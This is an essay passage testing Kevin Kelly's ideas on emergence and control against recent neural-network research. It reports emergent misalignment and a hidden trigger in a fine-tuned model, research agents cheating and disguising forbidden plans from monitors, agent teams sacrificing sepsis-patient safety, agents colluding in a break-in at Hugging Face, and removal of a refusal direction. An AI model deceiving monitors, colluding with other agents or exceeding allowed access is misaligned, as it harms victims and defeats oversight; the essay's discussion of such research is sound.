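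The dispute continues over neural networks. kripken (2026), a blogger, describes a preprint in which Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel reject the common statement that nobody understands how language models work. In the title they call such talk "mysticism", on the grounds that the mechanism is known. It is known in the sense that engineers can write down every arithmetic step. But, as with Sims's equation, someone can know what a machine does at every step without knowing why the steps produce a good answer.

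### A stricter test of emergence

Thirty years after her review, Mitchell co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which sets out what a scientific claim of emergence would need. The paper applies the idea of emergence to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get bigger. On one test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

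Krakauer and colleagues don't think a surprising jump is enough. They require a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Water has one. An engineer can predict its flow from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking a single molecule. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explains its behaviour without going through billions of connection strengths. They list five signs and expect a real case to show at least some of them:

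- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation.
- Criticality: the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system works with a condensed internal version of its information.
- Novel bases: it develops a kind of internal alphabet for recording regularities.
- Generalisation: what it gains from one task helps with different ones.

They also distinguish between two sources of order. They use "knowledge-out" emergence for cases like squeezed quartz, which produces a voltage because of how its atoms interact, without anyone having selected or trained the atoms to do it. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from complicated surroundings. Finding a pattern in a model is less remarkable if it was already in the training text, and good answers alone can't establish emergence. That requires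 looking inside the model and connecting the small-scale mechanism to the large-scale property. They accept flocking, one of Kelly's examples, because researchers can state both the rules for each bird and what the flock does.

Language models have not clearly passed. Some sudden jumps turn into gradual improvement when researchers use a finer measure of success. Some abilities that nobody trained for may come from memorised examples or shortcuts. The most interesting evidence comes from a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But another study found that the representation was more like a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far is provocative but incomplete.

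Krakauer and colleagues also argue that even emergent capability would not be intelligence, which they define as doing "more with less". By this definition a calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it doesn't find one idea that covers many problems, as a gifted mathematician does. This argument is now less convincing than their test of emergence, which doesn't depend on it. Models that solve open mathematical problems are no longer much like calculators, and they would need to say what kind of proof would count as doing more with less.

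Neural networks easily pass Kelly's looser test, because the whole network can add two numbers though no single connection can. So his statement that they are the prime example of emergence is true in his sense but unproven in the stricter sense used by Krakauer and colleagues. The stricter sense also nearly reverses his slogan that human control disappears wherever emergence appears, because Krakauer and colleagues say that emergent properties give people "levers for control and design". If a network had a few simple internal variables, its makers could try to use them to steer it. A network with no such variables, only details, would be harder to steer. Kelly could reply that his shepherd already had such a lever, but then he should give up the slogan.

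### Who decides what to grow

In *Failure by Affective Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky mocked people who recommend neural networks for being "emergent, just like capitalism", because he objected to bad reasoning about AI. Kelly's political critics object to the same comparison because it makes capitalism look good.

Steven Best and Douglas Kellner, in *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory* (1999), argue that describing markets and firms as self-organising life hides the people who hold power in them. Suppose a company's board votes to close a factory. In Kelly's vocabulary, a vivisystem has adapted to its surroundings. That description leaves out the board members, who could have voted against the closure and whose names the people who lost their jobs may reasonably want to know.

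Fred Turner's history *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces this way of talking to the circle around Stewart Brand, founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, and follows that circle from the communes of the 1960s to Wired. Turner treats Kelly's hive as a picture of the networked "New Economy" of the 1990s. Many of the communes had tried to do without formal politics, but they still had leaders and followers, and women often did the cooking and cleaning. With few formal rules, members had little means of challenging the arrangement. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a group of people has no centre.

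A market can organise itself and still contain a few firms that everyone else has to obey, so none of this refutes the claim that markets organise themselves. Kelly is right that prices coordinate people who never meet. Nobody sets the price of bread for a whole country, for example.

That distinction matters for AI because "decentralised" can describe how a network works or who owns it. Kelly calls neural networks decentralised, which fairly describes the many small calculations inside them. But a single company may hold all of a network's parameters. That company chooses the training text, decides which behaviour to reward and who may use the model, and can switch it off. For example, Anthropic wrote the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave, however wise that document may be.

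Amodei fears, among other things, that a dictator or a company could use powerful AI to dominate everyone else. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since developers use similar methods and may build nearly all their systems from very few base models, which could then fail in the same way at the same time. Even a million copies of one model would lack the resilience of Kelly's swarms if they all shared the same flaw.

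Smart expects the concentration to pass. He predicts that by 2036 the AI ecosystem will be far beyond the power of "any oligopoly of tech titans", because "this type of self-organizing network has other ideas". Best and Kellner complain about this habit. A network of computers and companies has no view on who should own it. Whether Smart is right will depend on what training costs, which companies publish their models for others to run, and what governments allow.

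Kelly can answer part of this criticism. He said in 1994 that people remain responsible for the systems they don't understand, and Wikipedia shows that a large bottom-up project can do without a corporate owner. In 2026 he also called the book's neglect of social networks a "huge oversight". But he mentions that the book also omitted a planned chapter presenting the economy as "almost like an organism", which would probably have given Best and Kellner more to object to.

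Yudkowsky and Soares say that the makers of AI can't control it, while the political critics say that calling things out of control protects the people in charge. Both can be right, because a company can have complete power over whether to train and release a model but very little over what the model does afterwards. In that case "nobody could have predicted it" is a poor excuse, because the company knew from the start that nobody could predict what the model would do.

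Hanson suggested in 2008 that people should be allowed to raise pit bulls only if they can pay for the damage the dogs might do, and that AI developers should likewise have to show that they can pay, perhaps through insurance. The rule doesn't require anyone to understand how a dog's mind works, and it puts the cost on the person who chose to raise the dog. But Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will be left to collect the money, as the rule assumes someone will.

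## What trained neural networks show on the disputed points

### Whether neural networks are what Kelly described

Kelly did not expect much of neural networks in 1994. In *Out of Control* he wrote that they had achieved "only limited success", although they were useful for recognising patterns. The connectionists, who hoped to get intelligence out of webs of simple units, had briefly imagined that reason would assemble itself in a big enough web. "That dream vanished as soon as they tried it," he wrote. He thought researchers in artificial evolution were pursuing the same dream more patiently, but he worried that evolution would take too long.

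In 2026 Kelly called neural networks "a perfect example" of what he had written about. He retracted nothing, though his sentence about the vanished dream seems to need retracting. In his defence, *Out of Control* already lists "silicon neural net chips" among its artificial vivisystems, so he classified networks correctly but misjudged how far they would go. The networks behind today's chatbots needed both size and an enormous amount of human writing to learn from.

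In *Out of Control*, Kelly treats learning and evolution as closely related. He calls directed evolution, in which people choose what to select for, "another name for supervised learning", which means learning from examples with known answers. In both cases a person picks the measure of success, but evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help, whereas training calculates which changes will help. For example, when a network gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text, the training program works out whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would have improved the prediction, then adjusts them all accordingly.

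Kelly interviewed David Ackley, who studied neural networks and evolution at the telephone research company Bellcore. Ackley ranked ways of learning by how much the teacher tells the learner. A good teacher gives the answer, a weaker one says only "warmer" or "colder", and natural selection only kills those that fail. According to *Out of Control*, Ackley and his colleague Michael Littman evolved about a million small programs on 16,000 processors. In one run the programs passed on only the code they had inherited, as animals do. In another they could also pass on improvements acquired during their lives, and this run found solutions almost twice as good. Training gives a neural network much more guidance than these programs had, so the book already contained a reason to think that blind selection would do worse than methods that use more information.

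Training also gives a network's makers more control than natural evolution would. A single company chooses how the network is scored and can stop the run. Afterwards it can freeze the connection strengths, copy them, and repeat the same prompt while recording every number the network computes. Tom Ray had similar access to his self-copying programs, and boasted to Kelly that he could look at anything in their world "without walking around crushing plants".

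Of Kelly's four swarm features, trained neural networks clearly have only the dense connections. No unit in a finished network commands the others, but during training a single procedure adjusts all of them to improve a single score. Each unit reacts only to the numbers that reach it, as an autonomous part would, but Kelly also says that autonomous parts don't react "in lock step". The units of a typical language model do, one layer after another in a fixed order, rather like his assembly line. Loops are mostly missing too. In each step of the calculation, signals run only from input to output, and a loop appears only when the word just produced becomes part of the input for the next one.

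A neural network is an excellent example of a grown system but a rather poor example of a swarm. Researchers could use networks to measure how much each of Kelly's swarm features contributes to lifelike behaviour. For example, they could train several networks of the same size on the same text, some with internal loops and some without, and compare how well they adapt to new tasks and survive damage. The leading language networks had internal loops until about 2017, when researchers began to drop them for one-way designs that were easier to train at scale. This suggests that loops may matter less to lifelike behaviour than Kelly thought.

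### How far people can understand them

Kelly's example of a useful thing that nobody understands is an evolved drug. A laboratory tests billions of random molecules against a target in the body, keeps those that stick, varies them and tests again. Within ten generations it may have a drug that works, but Kelly writes that "we have no idea of how or why". That may be true at first, but chemists can then study how the drug binds. Similarly, Anthropic says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of its research for general readers, that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us", and interpretability researchers are trying to understand them afterwards.

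In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single units in the model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal signals using "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then strengthened or suppressed a feature in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as they expected.

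When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". Replacing them with the features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked in two steps and had not simply memorised the answer. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line were active before the line began, so it was planning ahead, although its training had only scored it on predicting the next word.

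To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it produced the textbook explanation of carrying the one. Evidently, people can't rely on a model's own explanation of how it works. In *Out of Control*, Kelly bet that artificial intelligence would be "not very humanlike" and would include kinds of thinking that people could use but not understand. The addition example fits the first half of his bet better than the second, because the method was strange but the researchers worked it out.

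The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model, because the prompts were short, the published examples were successes, and their second network captured only part of what the original was doing. Tracing one answer at a time also falls well short of the stricter test that Krakauer and colleagues set for emergence, which requires a brief description that predicts behaviour in general.

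Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one pattern of internal activity that largely governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers can strengthen or remove this pattern, which gives them real control over refusal, though refusal is only a small part of what a model does. The technique was in practical use by 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents edited the pattern when they trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

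Researchers would have a convincing answer to Kelly if they could predict a new model's faults in advance, which is harder than explaining its output afterward. They would look only at the inside of the model and write down which faults it would show and when, including faults that nobody had planted for them to find. If months of ordinary use confirmed the predictions, a grown system would be understandable in the sense that matters for safety.

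### Whether training can fix one fault without causing others

Kauffman told Kelly that a breeder can't select out unwanted side effects. The most striking support for this comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and got code with security holes and no warning. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its makers wanted. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

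The researchers also trained a model on the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. That model's answers did not turn nasty, so the code itself was not the cause. More likely, the original model learned something general about the sort of character who would slip bad code to a trusting user, which fits Amodei's view that training selects among characters. Another version misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, so ordinary testing could have missed the fault. The researchers chose the questions behind the 20% figure, so it does not measure how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

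Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions, leaking private information and giving confident answers to questions the model couldn't answer. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

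The scoring was designed to catch narrow fixes. Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved on every one. A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked in models up to 4.7 times the size. When the agents had only one test to aim at, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, which is roughly what Kauffman would have predicted.

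The agents also beat 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on, passing the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because each human had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. The agents also didn't fully fix any of the faults. In two runs on flattery with the full set-up, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one.

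Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one fault can worsen another and that their methods may have harmed abilities the team didn't measure. Monitors also caught the research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

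These results are compatible, because Betley and colleagues found a fault that nobody had been testing for, while the agents reduced faults for which good tests already existed. Nobody has shown that a repaired model is free of new faults elsewhere. To find out, one team could repair a large model, and a second team, not knowing what had been repaired, could compare it with the original over weeks of varied work and after further training. If repeated searches found no new faults, Kauffman's "You can't" would look wrong in practice.

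### Whether groups of AI agents do things nobody intended

A company can test a model alone and then put it to work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a team. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine (a manager and eight coders), all running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

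No agent could meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each, an average of about $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce costs, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model to see what they chose.

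With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So a company can't assume that a more capable model makes a safer team, or that a team that does well on one job will do well on another.

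Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Coders kept to their own piece of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data or repair a failure they saw. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. The difference shrank to about 4 points after the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news job. The method also has a weakness, because another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour and already knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support its judgements with quotations.

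Group chat helped some models but not others, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. It worked nearly as well on the news job, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

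This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a swarm will look after itself, but it isn't a pure test of Kelly's idea. The team had a manager at its hub, and the coders in the basic version couldn't talk to one another. Many of the teams also never ran the program they were building, whereas Kelly's scout bees visit the sites they dance for. Still, the successful remedy added authority at one point, which fits Kelly's preference for hybrids. All the models came from one company, and the researchers judged good behaviour by what the single agent chose, which is reasonable for sepsis but not always right. Trials with other companies' models, on jobs where a team could meet every goal, would show whether the problem is general.

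In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that many supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and joined the attack.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra argue that the break-in is evidence of a limit rather than a rebellion. They call language models "plot extenders" because a model carries on with whatever story its instructions have started and can't step back, as a person could, when the story becomes absurd. They see a contradiction in the usual fear of rogue AI, which imagines a mind clever enough to overpower everyone but too stupid to see that its orders make no sense.

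That is a good reply to stories about a machine that takes an order too literally. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, whose imagined AI could fully understand what people want and not care. It is also little help to someone whose system agents have broken into. The agents did something their makers had not intended on either reading, but experiments could separate the two. If agents stop once their instructions make clear that a break-in is forbidden and won't help their score, they were probably extending a plot. If they carry on and hide it, calling them "rogue" starts to seem fair.

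### Whether AI yet makes itself smarter

The experiments with AI researchers also bear on Kelly's June 2026 remark that no AI yet makes itself smarter. Two months later, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours and used roughly 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score on a test covering the ten faults to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 improved the other model's conduct, not its intelligence, and people had chosen the faults and the test.

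Google DeepMind gave differing accounts that autumn of how much AI was speeding up its progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the laboratory had seen no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress would have slowed without that help.

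Kelly's remark still holds for an AI that improves itself with no people involved. It is much less secure if the AI counts as one worker in a laboratory that builds the next AI. A useful test would compare how long a laboratory takes to reach a given improvement with its newest models and with last year's, using the same staff and computing power.
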